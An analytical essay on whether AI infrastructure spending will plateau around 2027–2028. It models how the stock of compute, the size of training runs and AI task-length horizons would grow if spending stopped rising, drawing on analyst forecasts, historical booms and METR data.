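In September 2025, analysts expected spending to grow 7% in 2027. In the second half of 2026, they expected about the same growth in 2028, even though spending had roughly doubled in the meantime. This suggests that much of the predicted plateau comes from how analysts forecast.

Forecasts level off partly because analysts lack information about later years. Companies usually tell investors what they will spend this year, and sometimes hint at the next. Wachter and Wachter (2026) found that by June 2026 none of the five hyperscalers had given formal guidance for 2027 in a regulatory filing. In their working paper for America's National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, they estimated $1.09 trillion for that year from signed leases, customer contracts and revenue targets. Much less of this evidence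 exists for 2029, and analysts without evidence of a change tend to forecast something close to the previous year's figure.

A forecast built from a list of known projects will also tail off, even if spending keeps growing, because developers have not yet announced many of the data centres they will open in 2029.

Averaging forecasts can also produce a plateau that no analyst expects. Suppose half of analysts think spending will grow 40% in 2028, from $1.1 trillion to $1.54 trillion, while the other half expect it to fall 25%, to $825 billion. The average is $1.18 trillion, which rounds to the consensus figure. A flat consensus could mean that most analysts expect a plateau, or that some expect a boom and others a crash. Vanguard's series gives only the average, so it doesn't show which is the case.

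### Railways, electricity and telecoms

Earlier infrastructure booms offer some evidence about what happens after a peak, but they are usually compared by the size of the peak, which doesn't show much about what spending did next. A chart by Parekh puts peak investment at 2.2% of American GDP for railways, 1.1% for the internet and telecoms, and 0.5% for electrification, against 3.6% for AI. Goldman Sachs puts the peaks of earlier buildouts at 2–5% of GDP, which would make AI unexceptional. The sources also measure AI differently. Goldman counts only AI investment located in the United States, while Wachter and Wachter divide the hyperscalers' worldwide capex by American GDP and get 3.4% for 2027.

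American railway construction levelled off when averaged over decades. Wachter and Wachter report that the network grew from about 9,000 miles of track in 1850 to 164,000 in 1890 and peaked at 254,000 in 1916. That is about 3,900 miles a year before 1890 and 3,500 a year from then until the peak. The network's growth rate fell from 7.5% a year to 1.7% because the railways were adding similar mileage to a much larger network. These averages hide several deep slumps, including one after the financial panic of 1873. About 63% of the peak mileage was eventually abandoned, but mostly decades later, after cars and motorways had taken much of the traffic.

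**Electrification** was slower, taking roughly 40 years to spread from power companies to factories and services, according to Wachter and Wachter. Investment had a low peak, which suggests that it was spread over a long period. American utilities then cut construction sharply in the Depression of the 1930s, but the whole economy was shrinking, so the cut is weak evidence of whether a technology boom levels off without a wider downturn.

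Telecoms is the clearest case of a fall in spending. In the late 1990s companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than customers needed, and investment dropped steeply after 2000. Wachter and Wachter put peak investment at about 1.5% of GDP, somewhat higher than Parekh's estimate.

So there is no clean precedent for spending that rises this fast and then stays high. AI also differs from all three in how quickly its equipment wears out. Railway track and fibre last for decades, but Wachter and Wachter assume that AI capital loses a quarter of its value every year. On their figures, the five companies would own about $2.2 trillion of it at the end of 2027, and would have to spend at least about $540 billion a year replacing worn-out equipment to maintain that capacity.

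But if companies decided they had enough AI capacity and only replaced old equipment, their spending would fall to this floor, which is half of what they are expected to spend in 2027. That drop almost exactly matches the collapse path in the first section. Spending $1.1 trillion a year makes sense only if they want their stock of AI capital to keep growing, eventually to around $4.4 trillion.

### What investment implies about expected growth

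Wachter and Wachter use investment data to infer companies' beliefs about how productive AI is. In their model, a company keeps buying equipment until the last dollar spent earns just enough to cover wear and tear and the return its investors require. The ideal amount of capital is then proportional to productivity, so companies would want twice as much capital if AI became twice as productive.

The calculation starts from 2022, when the five hyperscalers spent $155 billion. If that was just enough to replace a quarter of their capital, they owned K = $620 billion. Now suppose that AI's productivity is multiplied by b. Over the four years from 2024 to 2027, companies have to pay for:

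- the first year's wear on the old stock, 0.25K
- the extra capital they now want, (b − 1)K
- three years' wear on the larger stock, 0.75bK

This adds up to K(1.75b − 0.75). Actual and forecast spending for the four years totals $2,452 billion, which gives b ≈ 2.7, so the spending breaks even only if AI has become about 2.7 times as productive.

The result shows what companies' spending implies they believe, and they could be wrong. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the investment may be a bubble. Companies may also be overinvesting because each hopes to win most of the market. To test this, Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation as if each company expected to be the only survivor, and still get productivity multiples from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. Rising component prices are a bigger problem than the paper allows for. It does not adjust for inflation, reasoning that general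 inflation is small compared with the growth in spending. But if memory has become much more expensive, some of the $2,452 billion bought no extra capacity, and the true multiple is lower.

The paper assumes a 50% chance of another 2.7-fold jump in productivity in 2029, and the same again in 2030.

| Further jumps | Probability | Yearly AI investment afterwards | Total addition to GDP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
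| None | 25% | $441 billion | 5% |
| One | 50% | $1,186 billion | 20% |
| Two | 25% | $3,192 billion | 58% |

The middle row nearly matches the consensus plateau of $1.1–1.2 trillion. In this model, spending holds level only if AI makes another large leap in productivity. Without one, investment falls about 60% below its 2027 level. Wachter and Wachter chose 50% to represent maximum uncertainty, so the probabilities should not be taken as forecasts. But the model is useful for showing how spending could level off while AI keeps improving.

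### Telling a plateau from a pause or a collapse

For the first few quarters, a plateau could look like a pause or the start of a collapse. The dip in 2023 was only a pause. The most useful signs are whether customers still want more compute and whether the strongest companies can still pay for it.

| Sign | Pause | Plateau | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use and rental prices of existing chips | Stay high | Chips stay busy, prices ease | Chips sit idle, prices drop |
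| Leases and orders for later years | Slip by months | Stop growing | Cancelled |
| Borrowing costs | Rise, then recover | High for weak borrowers only | High for hyperscalers too |
| New capacity in gigawatts | Dips, then rebounds | Level for several years | Falls and stays low |

Rental markets in late 2026 were evidence against a collapse. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that CoreWeave was largely sold out through 2027 and that prices for its older Nvidia chips had risen 30–50% in a quarter. Oracle had 97.9% of its AI chips in use and was renewing expiring contracts at a 20% premium. Both companies benefit from sounding sold out. Higher memory costs may also be pushing up rents, which makes high use better evidence of demand than high prices. Andrew Feldman, who runs the chipmaker Cerebras, pointed to memory costs in response to Elon Musk's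 claim that prices were rising only for large clusters.

Credit markets looked more like a plateau, because only the weaker borrowers were in serious trouble. According to Prior, some CoreWeave bonds were yielding around 18%, against about 5% for comparable government debt, and the company sold $3 billion of shares instead of borrowing.

A plateau would show up in signed commitments before it showed up in capex. Microsoft's leases on facilities that had not yet opened grew from $93 billion in June 2025 to $197 billion in March 2026, according to Wachter and Wachter. If that total levelled off, spending would probably follow within a few years. Accounting losses would come later, because companies may not cut the value of their equipment until well after they have stopped ordering more. Gartner warned in October that $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure was at risk of write-downs (Dina 2026,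 *AI infrastructure spending*).

Goldman Sachs' economists prefer to watch many indicators together, including imports of chipmaking machinery into Taiwan and South Korea, business surveys, memory prices and chip rental prices. In August, all were near their highest levels since 2022. However, 卜 notes in *8000亿资本开支不是顶* that detailed Taiwanese and South Korean trade data showed signs of a mild slowdown in June and July.

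Spending may pause even if demand is strong. An analyst at the research firm Dell'Oro, quoted in ComSoc Techblog's *Dell’Oro* (2026), thinks some customers may have bought early in 2026 to avoid price rises expected later in the year. If so, orders would dip once those customers had what they needed. Falling memory prices could also reduce capex. In either case, gigawatts and server shipments would show sooner than dollar figures whether the buildout itself had slowed.

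## From dollars to chips: how compute grows when spending stops growing

If AI spending levelled off, the world's stock of AI compute would keep growing, but by a smaller percentage each year. In a simple model, the stock more than doubles every year during the boom. Its growth slows to 81% in the first year of a plateau and then falls towards 40% a year. Developers could keep their largest training runs growing at the old pace for a year or two longer by moving chips from other uses, but the growth of those runs would then slow abruptly.

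### A model of the chip stock

The compute that companies add in year t is Aₜ = Sₜ × pₜ, where Sₜ is spending and pₜ is price-performance, or how much computing power a dollar of hardware buys. Their total stock of compute at the end of the year is Kₜ = Kₜ₋₁ − Rₜ + Aₜ, where Rₜ is the compute of the chips they retire.

Suppose that during the boom spending grows 1.7-fold a year, price-performance improves 1.4-fold a year and no chips retire. Annual additions to the stock of compute then grow 1.7 × 1.4 = 2.38-fold a year. After a long boom, the stock consists of this year's additions, plus 1/2.38 of that amount from last year, 1/2.38² from the year before, and so on. These add up to 1.72 times this year's additions, so the stock also grows 2.38-fold a year.

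When spending is flat, each year's purchases add 1.4 times as much compute as the previous year's, because price-performance improves at that rate. If the last boom year added 1 unit of compute, the stock at the end of that year was 1.72 units. The next year adds 1.4, bringing the stock to 3.12, or 1.81 times its size a year earlier. The year after adds 1.96, and growth falls to 1.63-fold. As the chips from the boom become a small part of the total, growth approaches 1.4-fold a year.

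The table also covers two variations. In one, spending keeps rising each year by as many dollars as it did in the last boom year, and so triples in five years. In the other, spending is flat and chips last only five years.

| Yearly growth of the stock | Flat spending | Fixed yearly increase | Flat spending, five-year chip life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last boom year | 2.38× | 2.38× | 2.38× |
| Plateau year 1 | 1.81× | 2.15× | 1.80× |
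| Year 2 | 1.63× | 1.97× | 1.61× |
| Year 3 | 1.54× | 1.84× | 1.52× |
| Year 4 | 1.49× | 1.76× | 1.45× |
| Year 5 | 1.46× | 1.70× | 1.40× |
| Total over five years | 9.9× | 23× | 9.0× |

Five more years of boom would multiply the stock of compute by 76. A plateau would remove most of that growth, but the stock would still grow about tenfold over the same period. The growth is similar, at 11-fold, if spending rises each year by 3% of its peak level, as on the plateau path in the first section.

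Delays in installing chips would add some compute growth at the start of a plateau. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If installation takes three months, about 16 million of these were running. Even if sales had then stopped, installing the rest would have increased running compute by another 25%.

### How long chips last

Epoch AI leaves retirements out of its estimates of total compute because the stock grows much faster than old chips leave it. That is reasonable in a spending boom, when retirements remove less than 2% of the stock a year in the five-year version of the model. Once the plateau has settled, they remove about 9% a year.

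Estimates of chip life vary widely. Epoch AI puts it at three to six years. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, argues that chips stay useful for only one to three years, because they wear out and newer ones make them obsolete. Companies spread the cost of chips over five or six years in their accounts. Fortune (2025) reports an estimate that big technology companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

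The research firm Alpine Macro, also cited by Fortune, thinks such fears are overstated. Better software has made Nvidia's five-year-old A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch, and older chips are still useful for inference. The blogger Sean Goedecke notes that in February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said the business had never retired an A100 server. Google says it has eight-year-old TPUs in full use. These are companies' own statements, made when compute was scarce and almost any working chip was worth keeping.

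If chips last three years, annual growth in the modelled stock of compute reaches 1.4-fold in the third year of the plateau, and the stock still grows 7.5-fold over five years. So even a large error in the assumed chip life changes the result much less than the end of spending growth does.

Companies short of electricity might replace working chips with more efficient ones. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, estimates that one H100-equivalent of new capacity needed 1,300 watts of data-centre power in 2023 and would need 550 in 2027. Replacing 2023 chips with 2027 chips would give a company more than twice as much compute from the same grid connection.

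### What a dollar buys

On a long spending plateau, compute growth depends almost entirely on how fast price-performance improves, and estimates of that rate differ. Epoch AI uses a long-run trend of 1.35-fold a year, with a range of 1.25 to 1.47. For the chips companies bought from 2023 to 2025, it finds 1.49-fold a year after inflation, with a range of 1.36 to 1.66. The higher figure covers less than three years, when buyers were moving quickly to new generations of chips.

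Epoch AI estimates that compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a range of 2.7 to 4.1. Multiplying annual growth in spending (1.7-fold) by annual growth in price-performance (1.49-fold) gives 2.5-fold. The share of hyperscaler capex spent on processors and servers also rose from 43% to 60% between 2022 and 2026, according to FactSet, which brings the total to about 2.75-fold a year.

More recently, higher prices have reduced what a dollar buys. TrendForce expects contract prices for server memory to rise about 270% in 2026, after a 64% rise in the second half of 2025. Together, those increases would bring prices to about six times their mid-2025 level. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that compute capacity was growing 2.6-fold a year, more slowly than in 2025, even though spending was growing faster.

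EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) reports TrendForce's forecast that AI server revenue will rise from $479 billion in 2026 to nearly $920 billion in 2027, while shipments rise only about 36%. Revenue per server would therefore rise 41%. For buyers to get 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, the average server would have to become almost twice as powerful. That would be a large improvement for one year, though chips are improving quickly. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom's shipments of TPUs to Google rose about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while the total computing power of the chips shipped doubled.

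The effect of memory prices on chip prices depends on chipmakers' profit margins. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts memory at 63% of the component cost of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B200 costs about $6,400 to make, and Nvidia's chief executive said it would sell for $30,000 to $40,000. If memory's share of the B200's cost is also 63%, doubling the price of memory adds about $4,000. Nvidia could pass on only the extra cost and raise the chip's price by 10–13%, or keep its percentage margin and raise the price by 63%.

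Suppose spending is flat and price-performance stalls for the first two years of the plateau, then resumes improving 1.4-fold a year. The stock grows 1.58-fold in the first year and 1.37-fold in the second. Over five years it grows 5.7-fold instead of 9.9-fold. But a plateau would probably ease the shortage. Memory makers are opening new factories in 2027, and if orders stopped growing as those factories expanded production, prices could fall and a fixed budget would buy more.

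Some of the extra spending on memory also adds capacity that a count of arithmetic operations doesn't include. AI agents, which work through long tasks with little supervision, need a lot of memory and fast connections between chips. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running them grew 4.6-fold in the year when raw compute grew 2.6-fold.

### Nesov's calculation for training systems

Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) applies similar reasoning to the large groups of connected chips that train the largest models. It assumes that each group runs for about three and a half months at 40% of its theoretical speed.

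| Year | Training system | Cost | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s | – | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | $4–5 billion | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips | $22–28 billion | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 2028, if the trend holds | – | $140 billion | 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

The computing power of these systems rises about 160-fold between 2022 and 2026, or 3.55-fold a year. Most of that growth comes from higher spending, as the cost of a system rises 2.35-fold a year. Nesov considers a cost of $140 billion in 2028 just about plausible. By 2030 the trend would require $770 billion, which a company probably couldn't raise unless AI had become far more valuable by then.

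Once funding stops rising, compute grows only through improvements in price-performance, and its growth rate falls from 3.55-fold to 1.4-fold a year. At the faster rate, the compute of training systems grows about 2,000-fold in the six years from 2022 to 2028. Another 2,000-fold increase at the slower rate would take about 22 years (log 2,000 ÷ log 1.4), until 2050.

In this calculation, growth in the size of training systems drops at once, while growth in the world's stock of chips slows over several years. This is because a developer that builds each training system from new chips gets only what its current budget buys. Older chips still add to the world's total, but they do not make the new system larger.

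### Replies on margins and chip output

Commenters on the essay argued that a slowdown would cut chipmakers' profits. Nvidia can charge several times what its chips cost to make because buyers compete for them. If it could no longer charge so much, the same budget would buy more chips. Nesov replied that even if removing profit margins cut a system's cost by 60%, this would save only 2.8 of the 22 years. A later comment put Nvidia's margin at about 25% of a data centre's cost, in which case removing it would save less than one year. Either way, it is a one-time gain, and Google already gets part of it by using its own chips.

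Another reply counted chips instead of dollars and broke growth down the same way Dean did. In that forecast, computing power per unit of chip area improves 1.35-fold a year, total chip area produced grows 1.65-fold, and the leading developer's share of the world's compute grows 1.5-fold. The product is about 3.3-fold growth a year, close to Nesov's figure.

Chip area can grow that fast only while AI takes over factory capacity built for other products. Dean estimates that AI chips used at most 3% of the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the main manufacturer, in 2023 and could use up to 40% by 2027. After that, making more AI chips requires more factories, and Dean expects output growth to slow to about 1.25-fold a year. The commenter assumed that output grows 1.3-fold a year and chips improve 1.2-fold, for combined growth of 1.56-fold a year. At that rate, a 2,000-fold increase takes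 17 years instead of 22.

Nesov reached nearly the same figure by allowing spending to rise a little. The largest telecoms projects of the dot-com bubble cost $19–26 billion in today's money, and 25 years later the biggest technology companies could each spend about $80 billion a year. If yearly AI budgets likewise triple by 2050, and a training system uses two years' worth of budget, its cost rises sixfold, from $140 billion to $840 billion. The cost then grows about 1.1-fold a year, and compute about 1.55-fold. However, Nesov expects a painful fall in the early 2030s and then faster growth from a lower base, rather than a plateau.

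A harder objection is that price-performance may depend on spending. Chip designers pay for research out of sales, and each improvement has tended to need more research than the last. If sales stopped growing, hardware progress could fall to almost nothing. Nesov answered that the price-performance trend has lasted for decades, even though what drove it changed many times. He added that chip technology takes years to develop, so research paid for by the boom could still produce gains in the 2030s.

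The accumulation of chips from earlier years matters more than the dispute over margins. With flat spending and no improvement in price-performance, the stock of compute still grows 1.58-fold in the first year of the plateau because chips bought during the boom remain in use. If chips last five years, growth stops in the fifth year, when all new purchases replace old equipment.

Developers could buy somewhat more chips on a flat budget by reusing data centre sites. In a comment, Nesov describes a $200 billion project every two years, of which $60 billion goes on buildings, power supply and cooling. Alphabet spends about 35% of its technical investment on data centres and the rest on servers and networking, so cutting the data centre share to 15% would let it spend 31% more on servers and networking without raising the total.

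### From the world's chips to the largest training run

The compute used to train one model equals the computing power of the world's stock of chips, multiplied by the developer's share of that stock, the fraction of the developer's chips assigned to the run, and the length of the run. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. That is faster than the stock has grown, so developers must have been raising at least one of the other three factors.

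The five leading developers had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 38% of those in operation, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic had 1.19 million, about two-thirds as many as OpenAI. OpenAI's computing power had roughly quadrupled in each of the previous two years.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's spending was still rising quickly in late 2026. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026. If Anthropic's spending kept growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, their combined spending would reach an annual rate of about $1.1 trillion in 2028, roughly what analysts expect all the hyperscalers to invest that year.

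A plateau would bring them to the limit much sooner than the five years in Epoch AI's illustration. If they start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year, while the world's total grows 1.81-fold in the first year and 1.63-fold in the second, they would need 44% of the total after one year and more than 100% after two.

Deals already signed could still raise OpenAI and Anthropic's share of computing capacity during the first years of a plateau. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone plan to finance more than 20 gigawatts of capacity for the two companies by the end of 2028. That equals about 40% of the capacity Barclays expects developers to add outside China in 2027 and 2028, although some of the financed capacity may open before 2027 and some after 2028.

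**Training and serving.** Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025. In 2024 research had the larger share, and most of that share went to experiments rather than final training runs. OpenAI could therefore move many chips into a larger training run, but it has been shifting compute towards serving customers. If spending plateaued, investors would probably want more revenue, which would make that shift harder to reverse.

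The length of frontier training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI expects it to reach a limit of about nine months around 2027 (range 2025 to 2029). Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

The limit on run length exists because a developer that starts later gets better chips and methods. Suppose these improve together at a continuous rate g. A run of length L that must end on a fixed date starts L years earlier, with chips and methods e^(−gL) times as good. Its effective compute is proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is highest when L = 1/g. If methods improve threefold a year and price-performance 1.35-fold, g = ln(3 × 1.35) = 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's central estimate.

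Slower progress would make longer runs worthwhile. If methods improved only twofold a year, the best run length would be about 12 months, allowing a one-time 1.4-fold increase in training compute.

### Moving chips into training

There is a lot of room to reallocate compute at first because even the biggest training runs use a small share of the world's compute. As of mid-2026, the largest known training run was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. On Nesov's assumptions about run length and speed, that would take about 136,000 H100s, less than 1% of the chips running at the end of 2025. The training system Nesov describes for 2026 would equal about 3% of the 40 million H100-equivalents that Dean forecast for the end of that year.

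Suppose a run uses 3% of the world's compute in the last year of the boom, and its developer wants training compute to keep growing 3.57-fold a year, which is 2.38 from the stock times 1.5 from reallocation. If run length stays the same, the share of the world's compute it needs rises quickly:

| Year | Growth of the world's stock | Share needed for one run |
|---|---|---|
| Last boom year | 2.38× | 3% |
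| Plateau year 1 | 1.81× | 6% |
| Year 2 | 1.63× | 13% |
| Year 3 | 1.54× | 30% |
| Year 4 | 1.49× | 72% |

If a developer has 15% of the world's compute and assigns a fifth of its chips to the run, the run starts with 3% of the world's compute. The run's share could reach 13% if the developer raised its own share to 26% and assigned half its chips to the run. That would leave fewer chips for customers and experiments, and the chips in the run would have to be connected well enough to work on one model. For the run to reach 30% in the third year, the developer would need roughly 43% of the world's compute, with 70% of it in a single run.

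Longer training runs could provide some of the increase instead. Extending runs from three and a half months to nine would increase compute 2.6-fold, more than the 1.97-fold increase needed from reallocation in the first year. If runs had already reached nine months before the plateau began, this increase would no longer be available.

When a developer has no more chips to move to training, its training compute can grow only as fast as the stock of chips. In this example, if reallocation ends after the second year, growth in training compute falls from 3.57-fold to 1.54-fold in a single year. By then, total spending has already been flat for two years.

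## From chips to abilities: how much AI progress would slow

If a developer's compute grew half as fast, its AI systems would probably improve about half as fast. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, reach this result with a short model that links compute, research and ability. AI has since improved faster than they assumed, so their forecast dates are outdated, but nothing has yet tested their predictions for a slowdown. Progress might not look clearly slower until two or three years after compute growth slows, and letting trained models reason for longer could make up for part of the loss.

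### Measuring ability by the length of tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures ability as a time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate. It pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually defines a task's length as the time they need. An AI then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its success rate, which falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Horizons measure how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI runs. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

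METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. From 2019 to 2025, the longest time horizon doubled about every 196 days, or grew 3.6-fold a year.

### How compute growth becomes horizon growth

The model of Whitfill and colleagues uses four quantities:

- Y is the 50% time horizon.
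- C is training compute.
- E is experiment compute.
- A is the gain from better algorithms, so that A × C is effective compute.

Its first equation is Y = F(A × C), where F is some function that turns effective compute into a time horizon. The second comes from the economics of innovation and describes how fast algorithms improve:

dA/dt = k × A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here k is a constant. λ measures how much running more experiments speeds up research. If λ is 1, twice as many experiments give twice the progress, and if λ is lower, some of the extra experiments are wasted. β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve.

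Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of algorithms, k × E^λ ÷ A^β. More experiment compute raises this rate, and better algorithms lower it because researchers have already used the easy ideas. The two effects cancel, and the rate settles, when algorithms grow λ/β times as fast as experiment compute.

The first equation implies that the horizon grows at γ × (growth of A + growth of C), where γ is the percentage gain in horizon from 1% more training compute. Horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have stayed the same as models got bigger, though the equation alone doesn't require this. F is then a power law, meaning that ten times the effective compute always multiplies the horizon by the same factor.

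If developers also keep the same split between training and experiments, C and E grow at the same rate as their total, and the equations combine into one:

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

These are continuous growth rates, so halving the rate of fourfold growth gives twofold growth. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and use an earlier estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, so the horizon should grow about 0.9 times as fast as compute. OpenAI's research compute and its models' horizons did grow at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025.

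Most of the result depends on the assumption that better algorithms come only from experiment compute. If algorithms instead improved 3.5-fold a year regardless of compute, halving the growth of training compute, from fivefold to 2.2-fold a year, would reduce horizon growth by only 28%. Whitfill and colleagues infer the 3.5-fold pace from their data, though their confidence interval runs from about twofold to 37-fold. The original assumption also rules out a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research and progress speeds up without more chips.

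Hiring more researchers would make up for only a small part of a slowdown in compute growth. One version of the model makes algorithmic progress depend on both staff and compute, and assumes that OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year. In that version, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45%, compared with 50% in the basic model. Hiring would matter more in a deep slowdown. If compute growth fell from fourfold to 1.4-fold a year, horizon growth would fall by 76% in the basic model and by 65% with continued hiring. But a company whose budget had levelled off would struggle to keep expanding its staff by 60% a year.

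### The test on Llama and Qwen

If F is a power law, a plot of log horizon against log training compute should be a straight line for models built with the same algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family comes in several sizes trained with much the same methods. They estimated most of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They also ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

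The test had 30 data points. Whitfill and colleagues gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level, then fitted a single slope to all of them. That slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (an R² of 0.906). Part of the misfit arose because Meta trained all three sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the largest got less out of its compute than it could have with more data. Adjusting for this raised R² to 0.949.

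The fit covers a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute, but it is based on only two model families, and the gains levelled off slightly among the largest models. The test also held algorithms fixed, so it provides no evidence on the more important assumption about where better algorithms come from.

Doublings of the horizon are also not all equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people two minutes are barely easier for AI than tasks taking 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Outside the range of two to 30 minutes, difficulty rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the time people take, as METR assumes.

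### Why harder milestones slip further

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending plan to 2030, which the news site The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that computing power per dollar would keep improving at its past rate and that compute would keep growing after 2030 at its 2029–2030 rate. On this plan, OpenAI's compute grows at about its historical pace until 2028 and then more slowly.

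In the model, AI then reaches a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033, instead of 2029 under the old trend. The delay is seven years for a one-month horizon at 80% success, but only about two years for a one-week horizon at 50% success.

The delays differ because a slowdown causes no delay until it starts, and then adds the same delay to every doubling. Going from a working week to a working month takes about two doublings. On these rounded dates, the slowdown adds two years to that step, or about a year per doubling. The horizon would then double about every 19 months instead of every seven.

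Requiring higher reliability has the same effect as requiring a longer task. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the 80% horizon as h × (1/4)^(1/s), where h is the 50% horizon and s measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If s is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, or two doublings behind it. Two doublings take 14 months at the old pace and more than three years at the slower one.

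Diminishing returns would make the delays longer, because each further doubling of the horizon would take a larger multiple of compute while compute was growing more slowly. When Whitfill and colleagues let γ shrink as compute grew, the fit to the Llama and Qwen data improved slightly, to an R² of 0.972, and the delay to a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven.

A shortage of text is one reason to expect diminishing returns. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that a model with the sparse design many developers use could make good use of 400 trillion tokens, or word fragments, if trained on a 2026 system. Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, held about 240 trillion before filtering. Developers can repeat good text about five times with little loss, so they have nearly enough for 2026 models. A 2028 system would need 1,400 trillion tokens, which repetition probably could not supply.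 Video, or training on tasks whose answers a computer can check, might fill the gap.

### What has happened since 2025

One of the model's two starting points, that time horizons grow at a steady rate, no longer holds. In METR's updated data, the doubling time is 196 days over the whole period, but 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

Forecasters who allowed for some acceleration still guessed too low. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, while the old trend implied somewhat less than 20. By the time of Cotra's March post, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

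Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present METR's newest estimates in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. A one-week horizon therefore arrived at least a year earlier than the old trend implied, before any slowdown in compute could delay it.

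These figures are uncertain, but mistakes in measuring human working time are unlikely to explain the fast growth. METR's January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that errors in human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling times by less than 10%. METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger professionals, and this possible bias remained untested. Some of the acceleration may also come from the easy stretch that Fithian found between two and 30 minutes, which models crossed in 2023 and 2024. But the horizon later rose from about five hours to about 40 in roughly a year, well beyond that stretch.

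Compute growth sped up much less. If price-performance improves 1.4-fold a year, OpenAI's threefold yearly growth in spending buys about 4.2-fold yearly growth in compute, up from about 3.6-fold before 2025. Research compute probably grew more slowly than the total, because OpenAI was moving chips towards serving customers. The slowdown in the spending plan was not due before 2028 and had not begun, so the data cannot yet show whether gains in ability would slow if compute growth did.

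They do suggest that a given increase in compute has recently produced a larger gain in ability. From 2019 to 2025, horizons doubled about as often as OpenAI's compute, a ratio of about 1. Since 2024, horizons have doubled every three months while OpenAI's compute has doubled roughly every six, so the ratio is about 2. The table applies both ratios to a developer whose research compute grows as fast as the world's chip stock in the previous section's plateau model.

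| Compute growth | Horizon doubling time at a ratio of 1 | At a ratio of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recent boom (4× a year) | 6 months | 3 months |
| Plateau year 1 (1.81×) | 14 months | 7 months |
| Plateau year 3 (1.54×) | 19 months | 10 months |
| Long plateau (1.4×) | 25 months | 12 months |

At the higher ratio, AI progress in the first year of a plateau would fall back to its 2019–2025 pace, which few people considered slow at the time.

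The right ratio depends on what caused the acceleration. Since late 2024, developers have put much more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. This began as a small part of training, so developers could expand it quickly without buying more chips. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) estimated that developers could increase this compute to about 30 times the amount used for OpenAI's o3 model before reaching the limits of their existing chips. *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute. Faisal's figure of 3.6 months suggests that growth had not slowed by November 2026. If it does slow, the ratio should fall back towards 1.

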